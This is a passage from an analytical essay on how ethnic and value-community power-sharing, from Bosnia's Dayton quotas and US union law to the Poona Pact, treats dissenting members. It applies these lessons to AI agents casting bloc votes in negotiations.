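Even the victories have changed little in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Before the October 2026 elections, ODIHR (2026), an international election-monitoring body, noted that only self-declared Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs could run for the Presidency, and only in the region assigned to their group. One member from each people was due to take office on 16 November (Sarajevo Times, *Constitutive Session of the Presidency of BiH Today in Sarajevo*, 2026). A working group on changes to the constitution and election law was due to finish by February, but in October it still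 had two rival proposals and had not met for some time because of "summer, holidays, the campaign" (Faktor, *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao*).

The Dayton negotiators had tried to prevent this. They suspected that the quotas violated human rights, so they gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over "all other law" in the constitution. The Constitutional Court later decided that "all other law" doesn't include the constitution itself. Lebanon's constitution describes its religious quotas as temporary, but it sets no date for ending them, and they have lasted for decades. Reform needs the agreement of politicians who owe their posts to the existing rules, and Others have little to offer them in return.

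### Members who disagree with their group's veto

None of the Strasbourg cases concerns someone who accepts their group's label but disagrees with its leaders. How such people fare depends partly on how many members it takes to use the group's veto.

In Bosnia's House of Peoples, three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposal threatens their people's vital interests. Unless someone successfully challenges the declaration, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. After the 2022 elections, one party held three of the five Serb seats and another held three of the five Croat seats, so either party could have used its people's veto even if the other two delegates objected.

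These delegates fare better under Northern Ireland's weighted majority. If all five Bosniaks, all five Serbs and two of the five Croats support a proposal, the other three Croats can block it in Bosnia. Under Northern Ireland's test, the two Croat dissenters would decide the result, because the proposal would pass with 80% of all votes and exactly the 40% of Croats it needs.

In the Northern Ireland Assembly, 15 unionists can help to pass a measure that the other 22 oppose. A unionist who breaks with the rest of unionism therefore has more influence over a cross-community vote than a member who refuses the label, which gives dissenters a reason to stay in their bloc.

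A veto can also silence dissenters without anyone using it. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European states, warned in 2005 that Bosnian politicians don't hold a vote when they expect a veto. This gives the most uncompromising delegation a strong position, and a moderate delegate gets no chance to vote against their own side. The commission added that few people will vote for another ethnic group's party, even if it would govern better, so a group's leaders have less reason to fear losing dissatisfied members.

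Reserving seats for a group also raises the question of who should vote for the people who fill them. Under Lebanon's old electoral law, a Christian could win a reserved seat mainly on Muslim votes, and some Christians complained that politicians elected this way didn't represent them. But a Christian who disagreed with the main Christian parties might have had no other way to win. Letting outsiders help choose a community's representative gives its dissenters a chance to win, but it also lets rival groups interfere.

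### Does naming the groups keep the peace?

In *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, Juon (2020) studied how both kinds of power-sharing affect ethnic conflict. His dataset covers power-sharing institutions in 180 countries since the Second World War, or since independence for newer states. He examined how far each type protected particular ethnic groups, then compared this with later civil wars and coups. He also used opinion surveys to see whether people felt their group suffered discrimination and how strongly they identified with their group.

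A simple comparison could mislead, because countries often adopt power-sharing when they already fear a war. Juon therefore also used differences in colonial history, which influenced later institutions long before the conflicts he studied. This method helps only if colonial history didn't affect conflict in other ways, which is a demanding assumption. He also tested whether rules on paper reduced conflict by giving groups power in practice. His main findings were:

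| Outcome | Corporate power-sharing | Liberal power-sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion of groups in practice | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Grievances | Fewer among the groups it includes | No strong effect |
| Risk of conflict | Lower for the groups it includes, but with a backlash from others | No strong effect |

Juon expected corporate power-sharing to cause new conflict in the long run by hardening ethnic divisions and giving leaders the means to mobilise their followers, but he found only limited support for this. Critics who say that naming groups eventually leads back to war therefore have less evidence than they might expect.

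The results are much weaker evidence about dissenters. Because the study concerns ethnic groups, it can miss members who become more aggrieved while their group becomes less so on average. Civil wars are also a poor measure of how very small groups fare. Bosnia's Others make up 3.7% of the population and have taken their complaints to court, so a country can exclude such a group for decades and still look like a success in data on wars.

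### The case for corporate power-sharing

Defenders of corporate arrangements argue first that the alternative in Bosnia was continued war. Some of the parties at Dayton insisted on ethnic guarantees, and the mediators reluctantly accepted them to end the fighting. Even the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009 that the exclusion of Others was originally aimed at restoring peace.

Christopher McCrudden and Brendan O'Leary, whom Stojanović discusses, also worry about future wars. If judges can later strike down the guarantees that make a settlement possible, negotiators will have less to offer, and some conflicts may last longer. A group that has just stopped fighting also has good reason to prefer a guaranteed seat over a chance to win one. Juon's findings support this part of the argument, since corporate rules reduced grievances among the groups they included and liberal rules had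 no strong effect.

Liberal rules may also be less liberal in practice. Iraq's 2005 constitution doesn't reserve its top offices for particular groups, but by custom politicians have chosen a Kurdish president, a Shia prime minister and a Sunni speaker of parliament. Unlike in Bosnia, where the rules are written down, an Iraqi who rejects these categories has no discriminatory law to challenge in court.

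These arguments are strongest just after a war. They don't show that a country needs the same exclusions 30 years later, or that it couldn't have included Others from the start. Municipal councils in Bosnia have reserved seats for national minorities without giving up power-sharing. The Strasbourg court ruled out the total exclusion of Others but left Bosnia free to share power in other ways.

### Election losers in ordinary democracies

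Most democracies face no threat of civil war, but many still share power through coalitions and proportional elections. In *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997), Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory examined how power-sharing affects people who lose elections. They combined opinion surveys from 11 European democracies with Lijphart's measure of how much each country's institutions share power or concentrate it in a single majority. They counted supporters of a governing party as winners and everyone else as losers.

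Winners were generally more satisfied than losers with how democracy worked in their country. The gap was smaller in countries that shared power more, because losers there were more satisfied, and winners less satisfied, than in majoritarian countries.

This fits the idea that people accept defeat more easily if they keep some influence. A proportional system gives losers this influence without a list of official groups, and people who dislike the existing parties can start a new one. But 11 countries are a small sample, and they differ in much besides their institutions. The study also doesn't separate people who lost one election from those who always lose. In either kind of country, a typical loser's party usually has at least some seats in parliament, so a church dissenter whose agent casts every vote for the majority is worse off.

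### What would carry over to AI agents?

A negotiation between value communities would also need a list of parties. If its organisers invited only the church, the humanist association and a few other established communities, everyone else would be an Other. The liberal alternative is to admit any group of people with enough combined weight, whatever they have in common. Personal agents could make this easier by finding such groups and pooling their members' votes.

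Part of Bosnia's problem is that a three-seat presidency is too small to give a seat to a group that makes up 3.7% of the population, whereas a research fund could give that group 3.7% of its money.

Brussels offers a model for people who fit two communities. Its regional parliament reserves 72 seats for French speakers and 17 for Dutch speakers, and at each election voters choose which group's candidates to vote for. The choice applies to the whole ballot, but personal agents could let people choose issue by issue. A church member might then side with the church on school funding and with the humanists on embryo editing. Communities would still need some protection against outsiders who join just before a vote to change its result, so a short version of South Tyrol's delays could make sense.

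The difficulty of reform would carry over to AI agents too. If a negotiation gives vetoes to a fixed list of communities, their agents will probably use those vetoes to protect the list. A promise to review the list later is unlikely to be enough, given what happened in Bosnia and Lebanon. An expiry date would be stronger, especially if a more open system took over automatically when the communities failed to agree.

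The threat of civil war is the largest difference. Corporate guarantees may be justified despite their drawbacks if they persuade armed groups to stop fighting. The church won't start a war over embryo editing, so its leaders have a much weaker case for exclusive rights to speak for everyone on its roll. The case for such rights would be stronger in a negotiation over the far future if a powerful community could wreck any settlement it disliked.

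Value communities are also easier to leave than ethnic groups, at least for people who don't depend on one for their family life or income. Most such communities have no territory. The church's members live among humanists, so nobody would lose a vote because of where they live, as Pilav lost his chance to run. That would change if a settlement gave each community its own region, or its own galaxies. Dissenters would then live under their community's rules as well as its negotiator, and leaving the community might mean moving out of its territory.

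## What may a community impose on its dissenters, and what protects them?

A church may refuse to ordain women, expel members who remarry and ask the rest for a tenth of their income. Liberal societies usually tolerate such rules because anyone who dislikes them can leave. Political philosophers disagree about how much the freedom to leave can justify, and that freedom does not obviously justify casting a dissenter's vote against her own view.

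### Is the freedom to leave enough?

Chandran Kukathas, a libertarian political theorist, would let communities run their own affairs almost entirely. He thinks groups have no rights of their own, but individuals have a right to form associations, live by their rules and leave. In his view, the state should stay out as long as members can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would tolerate even communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages or deny their members ordinary medical care. By this standard, the church can adopt a winner-take-all rule, since the 300 members who support embryo editing are free to resign.

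The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that those with the most reason to leave their community are often the least able to. A girl whose parents take her out of school and marry her off young may have no income, no friends outside the community and little idea that she could live differently. Okin suggested that women in a strongly patriarchal minority culture might be better off if the culture died out or, preferably, reformed.

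The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar rejects both positions in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000). Kukathas relies on a right to leave, but the state he proposes does nothing to ensure that people have the money, language or confidence to use it. He also treats staying as consent, although most members are born into their communities. Shachar compares this to nineteenth-century American law, which left battered wives unprotected on the theory that a woman who stayed had agreed to her treatment. Okin, in Shachar's view, makes the opposite mistake of treating women who stay as victims who can't judge their own situation. Many of them value their community and want to change it from within, but under both theories they have to choose between their rights and their culture.

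Green thinks that internal minorities have rights against their own group, much as the group has rights against the wider society. Green also thinks that being free to leave is no substitute for those rights, because giving up a religion can mean giving up most of one's life.

It is less clear that Green's argument covers representation. Losing a fair vote doesn't violate anyone's rights. Being counted as a supporter of something you oppose is more troubling, and Campbell (2020), in *Exclusive Representation in Public and Private Labor Law After Janus*, makes an argument of this kind about American unions. Campbell holds that the government violates free speech when it forces people to let a representative they disagree with speak for them, and that compelled speech is worse than compelled silence. If that is right, a bloc agent might be allowed to leave the 300 dissenters' votes unused,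 but not to cast them for the ban. Even this modest change would decide the matter, because the ban would then lose by 900 votes to 700. (The church is a private body, so the legal argument would apply only if a government gave its agent the exclusive right to speak for members.)

The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers another way to limit a community's power. He would allow minorities "external protections" against the wider society but not "internal restrictions" on their own members. A guarantee that church hospitals never have to edit embryos would be an external protection, while a rule that stops members from having embryos edited elsewhere would be an internal restriction. Bloc voting makes the two hard to separate, because the 1,000 votes that protect the church from the humanists include 300 that the church casts against the wishes of the members who hold them.

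Other parties could refuse to negotiate with a church until it treated its dissenters fairly. Bhikhu Parekh, replying to Okin in *Varied Moral World*, calls it "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to withhold group rights until minorities reform themselves. His worry seems right here too, because the humanists would be judging a rival and would have a motive to find it unfit.

### Making the community compete for its members

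Shachar proposes dividing authority so that neither the community nor the state has a monopoly. In family law, for example, the community could decide who is married under its rules, and the state could divide the couple's property.

Shachar's main example is the *agunah*, a Jewish woman whose husband refuses her a religious divorce. Religious law doesn't let her remarry without one, so he can demand money for his agreement. Suppose the couple has saved $10,000. If state law gives each of them $5,000 after a year apart, whatever their religious status, he can't get more by refusing. He might still refuse out of spite. If the community can't make him relent, Shachar would let the wife turn to the state to end the civil marriage. The community would then lose some of its authority over her, so its leaders have a reason to solve the problem first. Shachar notes that an Orthodox organisation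 in New York lobbied for a law to help these women after growing numbers had left the community.

A case from Israel shows the danger of a monopoly. A Muslim girl's unmarried mother wanted child support from the alleged father, but only the sharia courts could rule on paternity, and they refused to recognise him as the father. The civil court said it had no jurisdiction. Israel's Supreme Court eventually let the sharia court's ruling on religious paternity stand, but held that a civil court could decide whether the biological father owed support.

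Competition doesn't necessarily favour the weaker party, though. *Transforming Transformative Accommodation*, a study of Palestinian-Muslim wives who sued for maintenance in Israel's sharia and civil courts, concludes that change runs in both directions, so the state's courts may also absorb some of the community's assumptions.

### Leaving an agent without leaving the church

The same division could work for representation. The church would decide who belongs to it, while an independent registry would hold the members' votes and record which agent casts each one. A carrier of a fatal disease could then keep attending services while another agent voted for her on embryo editing. This would make leaving much easier for the people Okin has in mind, though a husband who controls his wife's phone could still control her choice. The registry would need something like a secret ballot, with published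 totals and no receipt she could show him.

What happens to her vote matters even more than how easily she can leave. Suppose all 300 dissenters leave the church's winner-take-all agent:

| What happens to their votes | For the ban | Against the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take their votes with them | 700 | 1,200 | Ban fails |
| The church keeps their votes | 1,000 | 900 | Ban passes |
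| Their votes lapse | 700 | 900 | Ban fails |

Suppose that only 60 people, the 40 carriers and 20 of their relatives, are ready to leave, and that they would stay if the church accepted an exemption for fatal diseases. If they take their votes with them, the ban fails by 960 to 940, so the majority does better to concede the exemption and keep the rest of the ban. But if the church keeps their votes, it can pass the full ban whether they stay or go, and their leaving would only rid its meetings of 60 critics. The option to leave therefore gives dissenters bargaining power only if the community would lose something when they left.

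Letting leavers' votes lapse is only a partial remedy. Each departure would take one vote from the church without adding one to the other side, so 101 people would have to leave to defeat the ban, compared with 51 if they took their votes with them. The leavers would also lose their say on everything else.

Even exit with full weight does little for very small groups. If the 40 carriers left alone, the ban would still pass by 960 to 940, and the church could ignore them. They would have more leverage over the research fund, since the church loses a share of the money with every vote that leaves. To defeat the ban, they would need other people's help or a right that doesn't depend on their numbers.

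### When leaving looks like desertion

The church can reasonably reply that if members can take their votes and leave whenever they like, outsiders can buy them off one at a time.

Suppose the church wants a school subsidy worth 10 points to each of its 1,000 members and has the votes to win it 1,000 to 900. An opponent offers members 1 point each to withdraw and vote against it. Each member reasons that a single vote won't change the result and that the point is worth having. If 51 accept, the subsidy fails. The opponent has spent 51 points to deprive the church's members of 10,000, and even the 51 who accepted are worse off. Eguia found that members of voting blocs face a similar temptation and may leave even though they would all lose if the bloc broke up.

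Poor or persecuted communities have the most to fear from this, because their members are least able to turn down an offer. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that an oppressed group deserves more freedom from outside interference than other groups, even when it discriminates against some of its own members, unless it causes serious physical harm. He is writing about states that want to reform groups they have oppressed, but a state that encouraged members of such a group to withdraw their votes one by one would arouse the same suspicion.

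This reply works much better for the subsidy than for the ban. All 1,000 members want the subsidy, and the 51 would hold everyone, themselves included, to the common position if they could choose for everyone at once. The 300 dissenters never wanted the ban, so they have no shared aim to abandon. A community can fairly ask members not to trade away an aim they share, but it has a much weaker claim to their votes for an aim they reject.

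A registry can't know members' motives, but its rules could help. It could let members withdraw until a negotiation opens, hold them to their choice until it closes, and ban payments for withdrawing. Members would need to see the agenda beforehand. Otherwise, a member could find out halfway through that her church was trading away the one thing she cared about, and be unable to stop it.

### Workers who tried to bargain for themselves

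American labour law has dealt with these questions for decades. A union that wins a majority usually becomes the only representative of every worker in its unit, including those who voted against it.

The US Supreme Court's *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944) concerned a railway firemen's union that barred Black workers from joining. Federal law made the union the sole representative of all the firemen because most of them were white members. In 1940 the union asked 21 railroads for changes that would eventually push out every Black fireman, and didn't tell the Black firemen. The agreement it signed the next year limited Black firemen to half the jobs in each class of service and gave vacancies to white men until Black firemen held no more than half. Steele, the Black fireman who sued, lost a good passenger job to a white man with less seniority. He went 16 days without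 work and then got a harder job that paid less.

The Court ruled that the union had to "act for and not against those whom it represents". The law had taken away the minority's right to choose its own representative or bargain individually, so the union's power came with a duty to use it fairly, which lawyers call the duty of fair representation. Where necessary, the union had to tell non-members about its plans, give them a hearing and consider their views. It could still sign contracts that disadvantaged some workers, as long as it relied on relevant differences such as seniority or skill.

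The union could still exclude Black workers from membership, so they had gained a right to fair treatment by an agent they couldn't vote for. In the church, the same duty would stop a bloc agent from punishing its dissenters, but probably not from outvoting them. The agent could listen to all 300 of them, consider what they said and then cast 1,000 votes for the ban.

*Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* (1975) tested whether dissenting workers could bypass the union that acted as their agent. In 1968, workers at a San Francisco department store complained of racial discrimination in job assignments and promotions. The union investigated, agreed with them and began a formal grievance. Several workers thought correcting individual cases would never fix the wider problem. They refused to take part in the grievance process, asked to deal directly with the company's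 president, and picketed the store. The company fired two of them.

The Court held, eight to one, that the National Labor Relations Act didn't protect their attempt to bargain separately. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had supported Steele's case as a civil rights lawyer three decades earlier, wrote the opinion. He saw three existing protections for minorities: workers in a bargaining unit must share enough interests, the law guarantees them a voice inside the union, and the union owes them fair representation. He also reasoned that separate bargaining could set workers against each other, and that a company facing demands from several groups might be unable to satisfy them all.

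Cheap AI agents would weaken part of this argument, since they could compare many groups' demands and look for a deal that reconciles them. But they couldn't remove real conflicts of interest. The picketers, for example, probably wanted some minority workers to move to better-paid sales jobs, but the union's contract protected the people who already had those jobs.

The lower court had proposed a compromise that let workers act separately if their union wasn't doing everything possible to end the discrimination. This would have made the union's position as exclusive agent depend on its performance, much as Shachar would make a community's authority depend on solving its members' problems. The Supreme Court rejected the compromise. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, wrote that the decision made these workers "prisoners of the Union".

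Hull (2025), in *Prisoners of the Union*, argues that the 1975 ruling led courts to protect less and less collective action by workers who face discrimination. The Court had said then that the fired workers could still sue under civil rights law. In a later case, *14 Penn Plaza*, it let unions agree to contracts that send such claims to compulsory arbitration, which Hull regards as the culmination of the same reasoning. An exclusive agent could therefore bargain away some of its members' access to an outside court. Since 2018, American public employees have been able to stop paying a union they disagree with, but it still bargains for them, and they still count as part of the group it represents.

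### More seats, but whose representatives?

In 1932 the British government decided that the Depressed Classes, the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable, would elect some members of India's planned new provincial legislatures in separate electorates, where only they could vote. Mohandas Gandhi, who was in prison, began a fast to death against the plan because he thought it would divide Hindus permanently. B. R. Ambedkar, the best-known leader of the Depressed Classes, had fought for separate electorates, but he gave them up within days in the Poona Pact.

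In return the Depressed Classes got more seats. Vajiram & Ravi's *Poona Pact 1932*, a guide for Indian civil service candidates, gives the change as 71 provincial seats to 148. The text of *The Poona Pact* confirms the second number. Its provincial figures are 30 for Madras, 15 for Bombay with Sind, 8 for Punjab, 18 for Bihar and Orissa, 20 for the Central Provinces, 7 for Assam, 30 for Bengal and 20 for the United Provinces, which add up to 148. (Some copies list 25 for Bombay, which can't be right, because the total would be 158.)

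Only members of the Depressed Classes could fill these seats. In each constituency, the Depressed Classes first held a primary in which each person had one vote, and the top four candidates went forward. All the constituency's voters, including those outside the Depressed Classes, then chose among the four.

Suppose a constituency has 100 voters, of whom 20 belong to the Depressed Classes, and the four leading candidates in their primary get 11, 4, 3 and 2 votes. If the other 80 voters prefer the fourth candidate, he wins the seat, although only two of the 20 chose him and 11 chose someone else. So although the Pact doubled the number of legislators from the Depressed Classes, it gave the majority a large say in who they were.

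Ambedkar later also regretted the loss of a second vote, which he called "a priceless privilege". The British plan would have given the Depressed Classes this vote in the general constituencies, where candidates from higher castes would have had to court them.

Defenders of the Pact argue that even with separate electorates, the Depressed Classes' legislators would have needed allies to pass anything, and that a candidate who must win votes from other castes has practice in finding them. But a church could use the same arrangement to weaken its dissenters' voice, by giving them three of its ten delegates and letting all 1,000 members vote on which dissenters to send. The 700 in the majority would probably choose the three mildest.

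### How well would each safeguard work?

An opt-out for single issues would let the carriers leave school funding to the church's agent and take back their votes on embryo editing. They could stay in the church and keep most of its representation. The majority would lose bargaining power, since nobody will offer much for a promise of 1,000 votes if 300 members could withdraw theirs afterwards. An opt-out is therefore easier to defend if members have to use it before the bargaining starts. Shachar adds that nobody should have to sue for this sort of remedy on her own, because a lawsuit costs too much and invites ostracism. The community and the state should agree on the remedy's terms in advance.

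A large faction could have its own agent, which could make trades and look for allies in other communities. With a threshold of 20%, the church's 300 dissenters would qualify but the 40 carriers would not. Lowering the threshold to 4% would include the carriers, but the church could then have up to 25 agents, which is closer to the fragmentation that worried Marshall.

The majority's agent can still harm dissenters who have their own. The Black train porters in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Howard* (1952) had long had their own union, but a white union used its bargaining power to get the railroad to abolish their jobs. The white union argued that it owed nothing to workers it didn't represent. The Supreme Court disagreed and extended the reasoning of *Steele* to the porters. A faction's agent would need a similar rule, so that the church couldn't win the humanists' cooperation by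 giving up something that only the dissenters value.

The least burdensome safeguard is to publish the minority's position. The church's agent would attach to its own statement one written by the dissenters, which would give their number but not their names. If the firemen's union had been required to do this before it signed anything, the Black firemen would at least have known what was happening. Publication doesn't change votes by itself, but it helps dissenters find allies. The majority will probably resist publication, because the humanists would also learn from it that almost a third of the church may not support a deal for long.

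A veto over listed matters suits a small group with one vital interest. The carriers could be allowed to block any deal that restricts treatment of fatal diseases. Like the vetoes in consociational states, this one would protect only what is already in place, and the majority might write the list. The carriers could also trade the veto away, perhaps under pressure from relatives who want the school subsidy. A right of the sort Green defends would make the treatment non-negotiable, so nobody could press the carriers to give it up, but they also could not trade it for something they wanted more.

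### Bargains with no end date

The remaining safeguard is a date for reopening the bargain. This matters a great deal for an agreement about distant galaxies, or for any treaty that AI agents could enforce for centuries, but only a little for a city budget, which comes up again next year anyway.

People change their minds, and their children may disagree with them. Suppose that each year 1% of the church's majority comes to accept embryo editing, while 0.5% of those who accept it turn against it. Dissenters, who make up 30% of the church today, would become a majority after 53 years. If the church's agent has signed a permanent ban, it will still be enforcing the wishes of people who have mostly died or changed their minds, against the wishes of most members at that time.

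The other safeguards protect people who already know that they disagree, and do little for these new dissenters. Once the negotiation has closed, an opt-out is useless and a separate agent has nothing left to negotiate. A veto can block new terms but can't remove old ones, and a minority statement from 53 years ago won't include anyone who has changed sides since. Only reopening the negotiation protects people who find out later that they disagree. Today's majority has a selfish reason to want this, because some of its members will become dissenters.

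Allowing a long bargain to be reopened has a drawback, because much of its value comes from being able to rely on it. A group that receives a distant galaxy would be foolish to spend a thousand years building there if its partners could take it back at the next review. Reviews could reduce this risk by changing how the parties divide future resources while leaving alone what people have already built. The church could also review its agent's instructions more often than the treaty itself, so that when a new majority forms, the agent at least stops arguing for the old one's position.

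An expiry date has no effect if the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, as they do in Bosnia. If the terms lapse instead, whoever does best without an agreement has the stronger bargaining position. A better fallback might be a proportional division based on a fresh count of members' views, whose result nobody could know in advance. The Poona Pact is a warning about choosing which terms expire. Its primaries, which gave the Depressed Classes their own say over candidates, were to end after ten years, while the reserved seats, which the whole electorate filled, were to continue until the communities agreed otherwise.

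Some decisions can't be reopened, because a review can't restore resources that someone has used up. A settlement that hands out everything at the start leaves later generations nothing to renegotiate. Under a settlement that instead released a tenth at the start and another tenth every 50 years, the church's new majority would find 80% still undivided in year 53.
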